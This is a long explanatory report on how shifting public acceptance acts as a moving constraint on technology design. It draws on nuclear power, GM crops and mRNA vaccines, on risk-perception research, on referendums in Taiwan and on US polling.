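# Shifting public acceptability as a moving constraint on technology design

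## Public acceptability as a constraint on design

Many technologies must be publicly acceptable as well as safe and economically viable, meaning that enough people must tolerate or support a design for it to go ahead. Unlike most other design constraints, public acceptability can change while the technology stays the same. A reactor that opened in 1985 may have been welcome then, unwelcome in 2016 and welcome again in 2026, without any comparable change in its risk of harming people. Because large technologies take years to build and last for decades, their designers have to satisfy the future public as well as the present one.

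Most of the evidence below comes from nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and mRNA vaccines. Nuclear power plants make electricity from the heat released when uranium atoms split. They supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), a review by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered in the laboratory, usually to make the plant resist an insect or survive a weedkiller. In 2019 farmers grew them on about 190 million hectares, nearly all of it soy, maize, cotton and canola. An mRNA vaccine delivers messenger RNA, a molecule that the body's cells use to build a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to respond to that virus. The first mRNA vaccines to be widely used were against COVID-19. In August 2026 US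 regulators approved the first one for seasonal flu, limited to people aged 50 and older, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026).

### Three terms that come apart

*Public acceptance* is what people tolerate or support at a given time, as measured by polls, uptake, purchases or votes. *Public acceptability* is whether a particular design would, at a given time, meet with enough acceptance to go ahead. Both are facts about attitudes, whereas *ethical acceptability* is the moral question of whether people ought to accept a technology, whatever they currently think of it.

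Whether a technology has enough public acceptance depends on who measures it and by what rule, as two referendums in Taiwan show. In August 2025, Taiwanese voters were asked whether Maanshan, the island's last working nuclear plant, should keep operating once the authorities had confirmed its safety. *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* (World Nuclear News) reports that 74% of valid votes were in favour. The proposal still failed, because the law also requires yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, about 5.0 million people, and only 4.3 million had voted yes. On 28 November 2026, a proposal to abandon the policy of a "nuclear-free homeland" passed with a lower yes share, about 62%, but 7.4 million yes votes, according to the preliminary count in *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026). The questions differed, so the two percentages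 do not track one opinion. The second vote was held on the same day as local elections and drew twice as many valid votes, which probably affected the result more than any change in opinion did.

People may also accept a technology whose ethical acceptability is in doubt. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, recounts a case from Louisiana in which a company invited communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". Communities nominated sites, but the company had not told them that the plant would enrich uranium or given them a quantified estimate of the risk. It had also consulted towns some distance away but not the people living closest.

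The third pair, public and ethical acceptability, can differ even when everyone has the facts. Several European countries have explored a shared store for nuclear waste. A poorer country might agree to host it for the money, and the project could then win every vote and permit it needed. Taebi argues that such consent may still be unjust if it stems from an imbalance of wealth or power. The public may also refuse a hazard largely because it is unfamiliar. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists voluntariness and the fair sharing of benefits among the factors that shape which risks people will take. These are plainly moral concerns, but the paper also lists familiarity and visibility, which arguably are not. Philosophers dispute which of the two standards a designer should follow.

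### The constraint written down

A *constraint* is a condition that a design must satisfy to be allowed, while a *goal* is something it should score well on. In car design, for example, a lighter car burns less fuel, but keeping the weight down makes it harder to fit airbags and anti-lock brakes. An engineer can treat both safety and economy as goals and trade one against the other, or can set a minimum level of safety and then make the car as light as that minimum permits. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) calls the first approach optimising and the second satisficing, which means looking for a design that is good enough on each count. Public acceptability behaves like the minimum, because a reactor that falls even slightly short of it does not run.

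The *feasible set* is the collection of all designs that satisfy every constraint at a given time. With x for a design, c(x) for its cost, a(x, t) for the acceptance it would meet with at time t, and θ for the threshold, the problem is:

```
choose x to minimise c(x)
subject to   g(x) ≤ 0       (the physical limits)
and          a(x, t) ≥ θ    (public acceptability)
```

Only the last line contains t. In practice, costs and engineering knowledge also change, but holding them fixed shows that the feasible set can shrink or grow with no change in the physics. Adding the last line can never make the cheapest permitted design cheaper, since it only removes candidates. The cost of acceptability at time t is the difference in cost between the cheapest design with that line and the cheapest without it. Because a depends on x, a designer can sometimes get back over the threshold by changing the design.

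Calling public acceptability a constraint on design does not imply that the public is mistaken, or that builders should find ways around it. Taebi complains that decision-makers and investors often treat opposition simply as an obstacle, so they ask how to secure acceptance when they should ask why people withhold it.

Public opinion reaches designers by at least five routes. Licensing authorities can grant, delay or withdraw permits. *Balancing Act* (Roithner, Velasco Herrejon and colleagues, 2025) describes how Norway has revoked wind-power licences after opposition from conservation groups, outdoor enthusiasts and local communities. Courts can intervene after construction, even without majority opposition. In 2021 Norway's supreme court held that two existing wind farms at Fosen violated the human rights of the Sámi, an indigenous people who herd reindeer there. Buyers and retailers can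 reject an approved product. *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna's potential blockbuster flu vax* (Pecci, 2026) names scepticism about mRNA as one of two possible limits on the new vaccine. Public funders can stop paying for research or purchases. Local communities can refuse a site, sometimes while the country as a whole supports the technology.

A single number a(x, t) therefore represents several publics. Wind Energy – The Facts uses a common division into socio-political, community and market acceptance, and a design may need all three. Engineers also have to translate an objection into something measurable before they can use it. Van de Poel describes this translation as a hierarchy from a value, through a norm, to a design requirement. In Norwegian wind power, for example, the value is the neighbours' peace, the norm is that turbine noise at their houses stays under 40 decibels,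 and the requirement is a distance of ten times the turbine's height.

That distance comes from Roithner and colleagues' least-cost model of Norway's electricity system in 2030, which is close to the formula above with real numbers in it. They used the regulator's framework, past licence decisions, research literature and newspaper articles to define levels of restriction on where turbines may stand. With technical limits alone, Norway has room for 580 gigawatts (GW) of onshore wind. Moderate social and environmental limits cut that to 265 GW. The strictest combination, which includes keeping turbines 50 kilometres from towns, leaves less than 4 GW, below the 5 GW that Norway already has.

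Costs rise unevenly as restrictions tighten. Most of the restricted cases cost about 8% or 17% more than the unrestricted system, which cost close to €5 billion; the higher figure applied where nature protection was strict. Under the strictest combination, the cost jumped to about €400 billion, which reflects the price the team put on unmet demand, roughly €23,000 per megawatt-hour. That sum indicates that no permitted system could supply the electricity Norway expects to need, not what anyone would actually pay. Allowing new transmission lines inside the country reduced the cost sharply.

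Other models give quite different estimates of how much public acceptance adds to system costs. *Engaging young people for a more inclusive national energy transition* (2025), a study of participatory energy modelling, cites work by Koecklin and colleagues in which accounting for people's choices raised system costs by up to 33%. *Cost optimal scenarios of a future highly renewable European electricity system* (2018) reports that costs rise only slightly when onshore wind across Europe falls to zero. However, the European model leaves out grid bottlenecks within each country, which were much of the reason the Norwegian case was so constrained. The cost of an acceptability constraint depends heavily on whether a substitute is available.

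The Norwegian model covers a single year, which is normal practice. *Global LCOEs of decentralized off-grid renewable energy systems* (2022), a review of studies of small stand-alone energy systems, found that 96% of the studies calculated only the cheapest final state, not the path towards it. Such work omits the time dependence in a(x, t).

### An invented example with three designs

Suppose a builder can choose between three working designs, A, B and C, which cost 100, 108 and 125. B and C stay acceptable to the public throughout. A becomes unacceptable by year 10 and acceptable again in year 25.

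| Year | Acceptable designs | Cheapest acceptable design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | A, at 100 |
| 10 | B, C | B, at 108 |
| 25 | A, B, C | A, at 100 |

In year 0 the builder picks A, which is the correct choice at the time. The *lead time*, the years between fixing a design and putting it into use, is 12 years, so the plant is ready in year 12, but it isn't allowed to open until year 25. The builder can wait until then with 100 tied up in an idle plant, or start again with B, which brings the total cost to 208 and opens in year 24, only one year before A would have been allowed. Stopping work on A in year 10 and switching to B helps only a little, because with even spending 83 has already been spent, and B then opens in year 22 at a total cost of 191. Choosing B in year 0 would have cost 108, and the plant would have opened in year 12.

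Choosing A saved 8 but risked having to spend another 108. If p is the chance that A will be unacceptable on completion, and the remedy is to start again with B, then A's expected cost is 100 + 108p. This exceeds the cost of B when p is above 8/108 (about 7.4%). Counting the income lost during the delay would lower this threshold further. The opposite mistake is much less expensive. Someone who starts in year 13 and chooses B based on current opinion will open in year 25, just as A becomes acceptable again, and will have overpaid by 8.

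C is never the best choice in this history. Its extra 17 would be justified only if B might also fall below the threshold, but the builder cannot rule that out in year 0.

A builder therefore needs a(x, t) ≥ θ to hold on the day of the decision and at every later date when somebody can still stop the project, throughout the lead time and the whole service life.

Taiwan's reactors went through a similar reversal. Kuomintang governments built all six in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). The Democratic Progressive Party took office in 2016 and wrote a phase-out into law. Voters struck out that clause in 2018, but the government still declined to extend the reactors' 40-year licences, citing "strong public objection" among its reasons. The last unit closed in May 2025, days after the legislature voted to allow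 60-year lives. The operator applied in March 2026 to restart Maanshan, and the regulator finished examining the plan that September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The November vote that followed does not itself authorise a restart. Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan votes to reopen door to nuclear power use* puts the earliest return at about two years away. Maanshan's two reactors did better than design A because they went offline only when their 40-year licences expired, so the reversals affected the extra twenty years.

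### Lead times and service lives

How much changes in public opinion matter to a design depends on how long it is exposed to them, and that time differs widely among the three technologies.

Reactors are exposed to shifts in public acceptability for the longest time. The three that joined the grid in 2025 had taken between 62 months, in China, and 163 months, in India, to build, according to the World Nuclear Association. WISE International (2025), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, gives an average within that range, 9.6 years, for the seven that started up in 2024. Both figures cover construction only, so licensing makes the full lead time longer. The reactors that shut for good in 2025 were 48.7 years old on average. Adding construction time to that age suggests that the public must tolerate one design for roughly 54 to 62 years, although the reactors closing now belong to an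 earlier generation than those opening. The risk of losing public support in that time is real, since four of the seven closures in 2025 were political decisions.

The consultancy AgbioInvestor found that a new GM trait, meaning a single added property such as insect resistance, took an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to market, up from 13.1 a decade earlier, and cost about $116 million. AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) explains that the data came from four large developers, BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta, which have an interest in showing that approval is slow. The total also includes time before anyone has fixed a design. The regulatory phase, at 51% of the total or a little over eight years, is probably closer to a true lead time. A trait's service life is harder to determine because it has no fixed end date. The trait lasts as long as farmers buy the seed and importing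 countries let in the harvest, so buyers in effect reconsider it every season.

Vaccine development can move much faster. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 went from a published viral genome to authorisation in about eleven months, helped by emergency conditions and years of earlier research. Flu vaccines have an even shorter service life because manufacturers update the strains for each season. If people object to an ingredient, the maker can in principle change it within a few years. But a company spends many years developing the mRNA method itself and then uses it for one product after another, so a loss of confidence in mRNA affects all of those products at once, including those still in trials.

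## Why public acceptance moves when the technical risk does not

Psychologists often model the decision to take a risk as a balance between the benefit and the risk that a person sees in it. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, give a simple version:

```
RT(X) = PB(X) − b · PR(X)
```

RT(X) is a person's readiness to take option X, PB(X) is the perceived benefit, PR(X) is the perceived risk, and b is the weight that person gives to risk. Weber and others developed the formula for individual choices, such as those about sport or money, but it also roughly applies to support for a technology. The formula does not include *technical risk*, which is the probability and size of physical harm as estimated from data and engineering analysis. Technical risk affects acceptance only by changing what people perceive, which many other things can also change.

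### Imposed, dreaded and unfamiliar risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr made an early attempt to measure which risks a society accepts. He used historical records to plot deaths against benefits for various activities. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) reports that the points fell along two lines, a higher one for voluntary activities and a lower one for involuntary ones. Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than imposed ones.

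Sjöberg doubts that voluntariness is the right name for the difference. Sailing one's own boat would count as voluntary and taking a car ferry as involuntary, yet nobody has to board a ferry. Historical records also show only what people have put up with, possibly without knowing the risk. Otway and Cohen (1975) note in *Revealed Preferences* that the alternative is to use surveys.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants judged the risk of each item and others the benefit. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by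 what factor.

Finally, participants rated each item on nine seven-point scales. Six covered how voluntary, immediate, new and controllable the risk was, and how well scientists and the people exposed understood it. The other three covered whether the risk killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people could think about it calmly or dreaded it, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal.

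The team averaged the ratings across participants, which left nine scores for each technology. Many of the scales rose and fell together. For example, risks that seemed new also tended to seem poorly understood. The team used factor analysis, which replaces correlated scales with a few underlying dimensions, and found that two were enough. *Dread risk* combined gut-level fear with the potential for many deaths and the certainty that a mishap would kill. *Unknown risk* covered hazards that were new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. Later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), added lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits to dread risk.

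Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 US residents. Some of their average ratings were:

| | Perceived risk | Dread (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Personal control (1–7) | Times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.36 | 4.04 | 4.92 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.28 | 5.97 | 2.19 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.56 | 4.10 | 4.41 | 4.7–7.9 |
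| Vaccinations | 20 | 2.57 | 2.56 | 3.71 | 1.6–1.9 |
| X-rays | 20 | 2.49 | 2.01 | 3.52 | 0.8–1.1 |

Nuclear power had the highest dread score and the lowest control score of all 30 items. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants dreaded them less than half as much. The last column, which gives the averages for the two groups of participants, shows that a high perceived risk does not always make a technology unacceptable. Participants ranked handguns as the riskiest item but on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk, while they wanted cars to be about five to eight times safer. In 1978, people most wanted to reduce the risks they rated highest, but that correlation had disappeared by 2013.

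The order of the 30 risks barely changed in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. This suggests that the two dimensions explain why nuclear power is harder to accept than X-rays in a given year better than they explain why support for nuclear power rises or falls within a decade. However, people in 2013 saw the 30 risks as less new, better understood and easier to control than the 1978 group had, and nuclear power's score for killing many people at once had dropped by about half a point.

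### How much the two dimensions explain

Sjöberg objects mainly to averaging the ratings across people. People disagree widely about any one technology, and averaging removes those disagreements before the analysis begins. Only the differences between technologies remain, and the two dimensions seem to explain 60% or more of them. When researchers analyse individual ratings instead, the figure drops to about 20%.

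Defenders of the method reply that the lower figure mixes two changes. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm*, a study of residents of Santiago, Chile, separated them. The fit was worse with individual data than with averages, and it worsened by about as much when the researchers tried to explain differences between people instead of between hazards. Both sides can therefore be right, because the averages may be enough to predict which of two technologies a country will find harder to accept, even though they predict poorly which residents will object to either one.

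Sjöberg also argues that the list of causes is incomplete, and that dread may be a result of perceived risk, since people may dread reactors because they already think them dangerous. A sense that a technology tampers with nature predicts perceived risk well, and in some data it accounts for everything that dread had seemed to explain. In a later review, Sjöberg concluded that novelty matters little. Sjöberg also found only a weak correlation, about 0.2, between knowing more about a risk and judging it smaller.

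One of these findings is that once an accident seems possible at all, people respond mainly to how bad it would be and much less to how likely it is. For engineers, this means that making a severe accident ten times rarer may win less support than making it less severe, even if both changes reduce the expected number of deaths equally.

### An experiment that hid the names

Correlations between ratings cannot show whether dread lowers support, so Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment, reported in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*. They asked 1,226 US respondents to choose a mix of electricity sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 50% in 2050. The choices included wind, solar, natural gas, nuclear power, and coal with or without carbon capture. According to Dove and Clark, in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, everyone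 received the same risk figures, including the number of deaths in each technology's worst accident. Half the respondents also saw the technologies' names, while the other half chose by the figures alone.

Those who saw the names chose a share of nuclear power that was 6.6 percentage points smaller. The researchers calculate that dread led people to choose 40% less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would have. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) puts the difference at about 40 large reactors. If the 6.6 points and the 40% refer to the same total, nuclear power's share was about 16.5% without names and 10% with them. But Axios reports a share of over 25% without dread, so the gap between the groups is more certain than either group's share.

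Because both halves had the same figures, the names must have caused the difference. This is strong evidence that people's aversion to nuclear power goes beyond its record of accidents and deaths. In this report, *dread* means the part of that aversion that the record does not explain. It includes more than fear, because the word "nuclear" may also remind people of long-lived waste, weapons or cost overruns, or make them doubt the figures. Some of those considerations are reasonable. The other names also matter because the shares must add up to a fixed total, so people who like the words "wind" and "solar" will give nuclear power a smaller share even if they do not dread it.

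Dove and Clark take the result to mean that safer engineering and better communication will not by themselves persuade people to choose more nuclear power. Comparing the groups does not test this, because the researchers gave both the same risk figures. Researchers would need a separate comparison, with a lower accident figure for some respondents, to find out how much more nuclear power people would choose if reactors were safer.

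The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for the electricity or live beside the plant. Axios judged in 2019 that high costs and cheap competitors were holding back US reactors more than public fear was. Finally, a single experiment can measure how strong dread is but not how it changes. Researchers could track changes by repeating the experiment every few years with the same figures.

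### Trust in the body in charge

Few people can check the safety of a reactor or a vaccine themselves, so it seems natural for them to rely on their trust in the company or regulator responsible. Slovic and colleagues proposed around 1990 that the earlier work had left out this trust. Sjöberg finds the evidence for its importance weaker than its reputation. In most studies, trust explains about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. One study by Michael Siegrist found a much stronger link, but it measured trust and risk with similar agree-or-disagree questions, which can produce a correlation by themselves. The familiar claim that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain rested on students' beliefs about trust, not on observations of anyone losing it.

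Interviews in Sweden suggest one reason why trust explains so little. Two small communities had voted in referendums against further studies for a nuclear waste store. Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg found that some residents did not particularly distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities, but still opposed the store. Sjöberg suspected that such people doubt science more than they doubt scientists, because an honest expert may simply not know what will happen to the waste. Later surveys supported this, as the belief that science does not have all the answers predicted perceived risk better than distrust of experts or organisations did.

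Trust could matter more for changes in acceptance over time than the 10% figure suggests, because that figure comes from comparing people with one another. If a scandal lowered everyone's trust by the same amount, acceptance could fall sharply across the country while the correlation between trust and acceptance across individuals stayed just as weak. Only surveys that follow trust and acceptance through such an event could measure its effect.

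### How one event spreads

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is the standard example of a small physical harm with large effects. The radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation, led reactors worldwide to operate less and increased opposition to nuclear power. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out to explain how this can happen.

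In their account, news of an event passes through "amplification stations" such as scientists, regulators, journalists, campaign groups and friends, who each filter the information, interpret it and pass on a new version. A strong reaction is more likely when coverage is heavy, experts disagree, the presentation is dramatic, or the words or images have strong associations. One particularly dramatic example was the report during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days.

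The public then responds through four further mechanisms. People use mental shortcuts and their values to decide whether the risk is serious. Social and political groups take up the issue. People also read the event as a signal of what might come next. A train crash with many deaths may therefore change few minds because people understand trains, while a minor fault in a reactor suggests that the operators are not in control. Finally, a place or technology can acquire a stigma, which leads people to avoid it.

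The effects can reach producers who had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French producers at first expected to benefit, but worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. The reaction can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

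The same process can weaken a response. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that caused little public concern at the time. The framework's main weakness is that it is broad enough to describe either a strong or a weak reaction after the fact, but cannot predict which will occur. Kasperson and colleagues presented it as a starting point for a theory that might eventually make such predictions.

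### Party cues

A party cue is a signal from a political party or its leaders about which side of an issue supporters should take. Kasperson and colleagues describe how such cues could affect public views of a technology. Once a risk becomes an issue in an election campaign, partisans escalate their rhetoric and recruit new supporters. People interpret later news according to the side they have joined, and their views can become quite resistant to conflicting evidence.

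If party cues are shaping opinion, supporters of different parties should move apart after receiving the same facts. A change in the risk itself should move most people in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. A national average can hide this difference, because a rise among one party's supporters may cancel out a fall among the other's. Opposition can also be widespread without party cues. In several national surveys, US attitudes to GM food were not strongly connected with political ideology, though a majority in one of them was opposed.

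According to the US National Academies, only some of the causes of opposition to nuclear power are specific to it, and others have delayed very different kinds of infrastructure. A designer who removes every objection to the reactor may still face objections to large projects in general.

### What the technology is compared with

Acceptance also depends on the alternatives. Sjöberg found that whether people think anything could replace a technology influences their attitudes to it. In the formula at the start of this section, a worse alternative raises the perceived benefit of X but leaves its perceived risk unchanged. Suppose a voter with b = 1 gives nuclear power a benefit of 50 and a risk of 60, for a balance of −10. If a gas shortage raises the benefit to 65, the balance rises to +5. The voter now supports nuclear power, even though the perceived risk is still 60, and may stop supporting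 it when gas is cheap again.

Concern about climate change can have a similar effect, because it gives people a reason to oppose coal and gas. A long-running US survey by researchers at Stanford University and Resources for the Future partly fits this explanation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change*, support for nuclear power rose from 33% in 2013 to 44% in 2024, while natural gas lost support and the two roughly exchanged places. But support for wind and solar power also fell, which climate concern would not explain.

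### Opponents who say no benefit would change their minds

The causes above all assume that people weigh risks against benefits, however roughly. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) argue in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* that many opponents of GM food do not. They surveyed a sample of US residents representative by age, gender and income, of whom 859 passed the attention checks. Participants read four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The researchers classified participants as absolute opponents if they rejected the statement "I do not oppose this" and agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

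After excluding 56 people who had contradicted themselves, Scott and colleagues found that 64% of participants opposed genetic engineering. Of those opponents, 71%, or about 46% of the whole sample, were absolute, meaning they opposed it whatever the risks and benefits. Participants also rated their disgust at four scenes of people eating GM food on a scale from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Scott and colleagues concluded that many opponents are following a moral rule, backed by disgust, and that evidence about risks and benefits will not affect it.

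Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of how strictly people wanted to regulate GM food, and it was a somewhat better predictor for absolute opponents than for the others. If absolute opponents really ignored consequences, their beliefs about harm should have had little to do with the regulation they wanted. Disgust was not a significant predictor for them once the analysis included risk and anger. Gray and Schein also think the question was misleading, because someone convinced that GM food causes cancer cannot easily imagine a version with great benefits and minor risks, and will answer about the food they believe exists.

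The original team published a reply, *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. Correlations alone cannot settle the dispute, since disgust at a food may lead people to believe it is harmful, or believing it is harmful may lead them to feel disgust. The role of disgust is also in doubt because people use the word "disgusting" for almost anything they dislike, as Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*. When they measured disgust as nausea or gagging, its correlation with attitudes to GM food was close to zero. Worry and suspicion were much more common reactions.

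Attempts at persuasion provide more direct evidence. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues asked 355 people to rate ten arguments for GM food, including its potential to prevent blindness and hunger. Absolute opposition was 35% among those who had not yet read the arguments and 29% among those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result rules out a large drop in opposition but not a modest one.

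*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, a later survey by the same team, found that 93.1% of opponents in France and 87.4% in Germany said that consequences did not matter. Yet *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a 2019 conference talk by the team, reported that opposition responded to arguments aimed at the moral objections. The most cautious reading is that "no matter how great the benefits" expresses strong opposition, which is unlikely to shift with more evidence of benefits but may weaken if the objection itself is addressed. For GM crops, that could mean changing how breeders alter the plant instead of promising a larger harvest.

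### When a change of opinion is reasonable

Such shifts can be consistent with the evidence, because an accident is itself evidence about the risk, particularly for a technology with a short record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 90% confident in an engineer's estimate of one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), but gives a 10% chance that the true rate is one per 1,000. At least one severe accident then occurs over the next 1,000 reactor-years. The probability of this is about 10% if the engineer's estimate is right and 63% if the higher one is.

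By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the person should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 42%. The expected accident rate rises by a factor of roughly 2.5. If those years had passed without an accident, it would have fallen by only about a quarter. A sensible observer's concern would therefore jump after an accident and decline slowly in quiet years, a pattern people often describe as panic followed by forgetting. A train crash would have much less effect, because people know from long experience how often trains crash.

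People also seem to become more accepting when risks fall. The share of judgements that an activity was too risky fell from 50% in the 1978 study to 26% in the 2013 one. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the risks had actually declined. US firearm deaths, for example, fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. The earlier group's strong environmental views may explain some of the difference.

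Kasperson and colleagues go further and argue that public reaction can correct the technical estimate. Standard risk analysis counts deaths, injuries and damage. An accident may also reveal whether the managers are competent and whether the people who bear the risk get any of the benefit, which standard analysis tends to leave out.

### Telling the two apart

One way to tell whether public opinion is responding to risk or to something else is to check whether opinion and risk estimates have changed independently of each other.

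| | Opinion moved | Opinion did not move |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk estimate moved** | Probably a response to risk, if the direction, timing and size match | Something else is holding opinion in place |
| **Risk estimate did not move** | Another cause, such as trust, party cues or new alternatives | Nothing to explain |

Whether a public reaction to an event is reasonable depends on how much the event should change estimates of future risk, not on how much harm it did. Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, but it gave people reason to revise their beliefs about how well operators could control a reactor. Researchers should also check whether the reaction spread to cases the evidence didn't cover. For example, bacteria in a Swiss cheese are a reason to avoid French versions only if the French producers are likely to have the same problem.

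Choosing an estimate is difficult because experts are not neutral about their own work. Sjöberg reports that nuclear specialists rated the risks of nuclear power much lower than the public did, but that the two groups gave similar ratings to radon, another source of radiation. Food specialists also differed from the public mainly on the risks they were responsible for. Estimates from outside the responsible industry or agency are therefore a better basis for the test.

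Public concern can also influence the official estimates. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and water because people were worried about them, even though it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were another significant source of exposure. In such cases, public opinion and the official estimate may move together because opinion has shaped the estimate.

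## How opposition to nuclear power became requirements on reactors

Public concern can change what regulators require of a technology as well as how they estimate its risk. US nuclear power in the 1970s is probably the best-documented case. Opponents rarely persuaded regulators to refuse a licence, but they helped change the rules every reactor had to meet, even though most Americans supported nuclear power at the time.

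### Support before and after the accidents

Polls show that American opposition to nuclear power was rising gradually before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many accounts treat as the turning point. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, found a moderate rise in opposition during the 1970s alongside continued majority support for new plants. In October 1978, five months before the accident, a Harris poll found that 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their community and 35% were in favour, a sharp reversal from earlier years. Another poll repeated the question shortly after the accident and found almost no further shift, according to Resources, the magazine that published the review.

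Other polls from 1979 were also mixed. In one, 42% said the Three Mile Island accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had not affected their opinion. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that only 23% wanted every plant closed. Gallup recorded a sharp rise in opposition to local plants between 1976 and 1986, the year a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, but part of that rise came before Three Mile Island.

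Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* notes that support for building more plants took three years to drop. In 1979 the Iranian revolution and an energy crisis made new plants seem necessary, but worry about energy had faded by 1982. On this account, support fell because people saw less benefit in nuclear power rather than more risk. A later poll fits this pattern. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, support fell from 55% in 1989 to 45% in 1999, although 60% of people in 1999 thought plants had become safer and the share expecting a serious accident had stayed at half.

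Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that support had recovered to 62% by 2010. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. One US poll soon afterwards found 39% in favour of more nuclear power, down from 47% the previous October (SEJ, *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*). In Gallup's polls, however, supporters outnumbered opponents until 2015. Gallup found its only majority against nuclear power in 2016 and connects it with cheap petrol. By 2019 the public was evenly split, with 49% on each side (Gallup, 2019).

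Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found that the share of Americans in favour of more nuclear plants grew from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Support rose by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, so party cues are unlikely to be the main cause. When Pew asked supporters for their main reason, 40% said nuclear power was clean or low-carbon and only 13% said it was safe. Among opponents, safety was the most common reason, at 44%.

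In some other countries, accidents ended nuclear programmes. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but about 94% of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. Germany extended its reactors' lives in 2010, reversed the decision after Fukushima and closed the last three in April 2023. By then, most Germans told pollsters the closure was a mistake.

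### How the wording changes the answer

Two surveys from 2026 show how much poll results depend on the question. Gallup (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults by telephone in March. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) used an online panel of similar size in May. Gallup and Pew do not poll for the nuclear industry, but the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, paid for Bisconti's surveys for many years. Bisconti's 2026 report includes advice on how to win over undecided people.

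| Poll | What people judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti, 2026 | Using nuclear energy for US electricity | 77% | 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Using nuclear energy for US electricity | 61% | 35% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Putting more emphasis on nuclear power | 46% | 25% |
| Gallup, 2026 | A nuclear plant "in your area" | 45% | 53% |

The first two questions are nearly the same, so wording cannot explain much of the 16-point gap between their results. Bisconti's figures include no one without an opinion, but excluding such people from Gallup's poll would raise support only to about 64%. The rest of the gap must come from the different samples, the switch from telephone to online answers, and the year between the polls.

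Wording matters more in the other two rows. In Gallup's question about emphasis, 26% of people chose the middle option, which was to keep the same emphasis as now. One could therefore report either that fewer than half of Americans want more emphasis on nuclear power or that 72% want at least as much as today.

The question about a local plant does not specify a site. When Bisconti asked about adding a small reactor next to the nearest existing plant, 70% found it acceptable. Even with Gallup's less favourable wording, support for a local plant has grown from 34% in 2001 to 45%. That support differs widely by sex, with 60% of men but only 31% of women in favour of a plant in their area.

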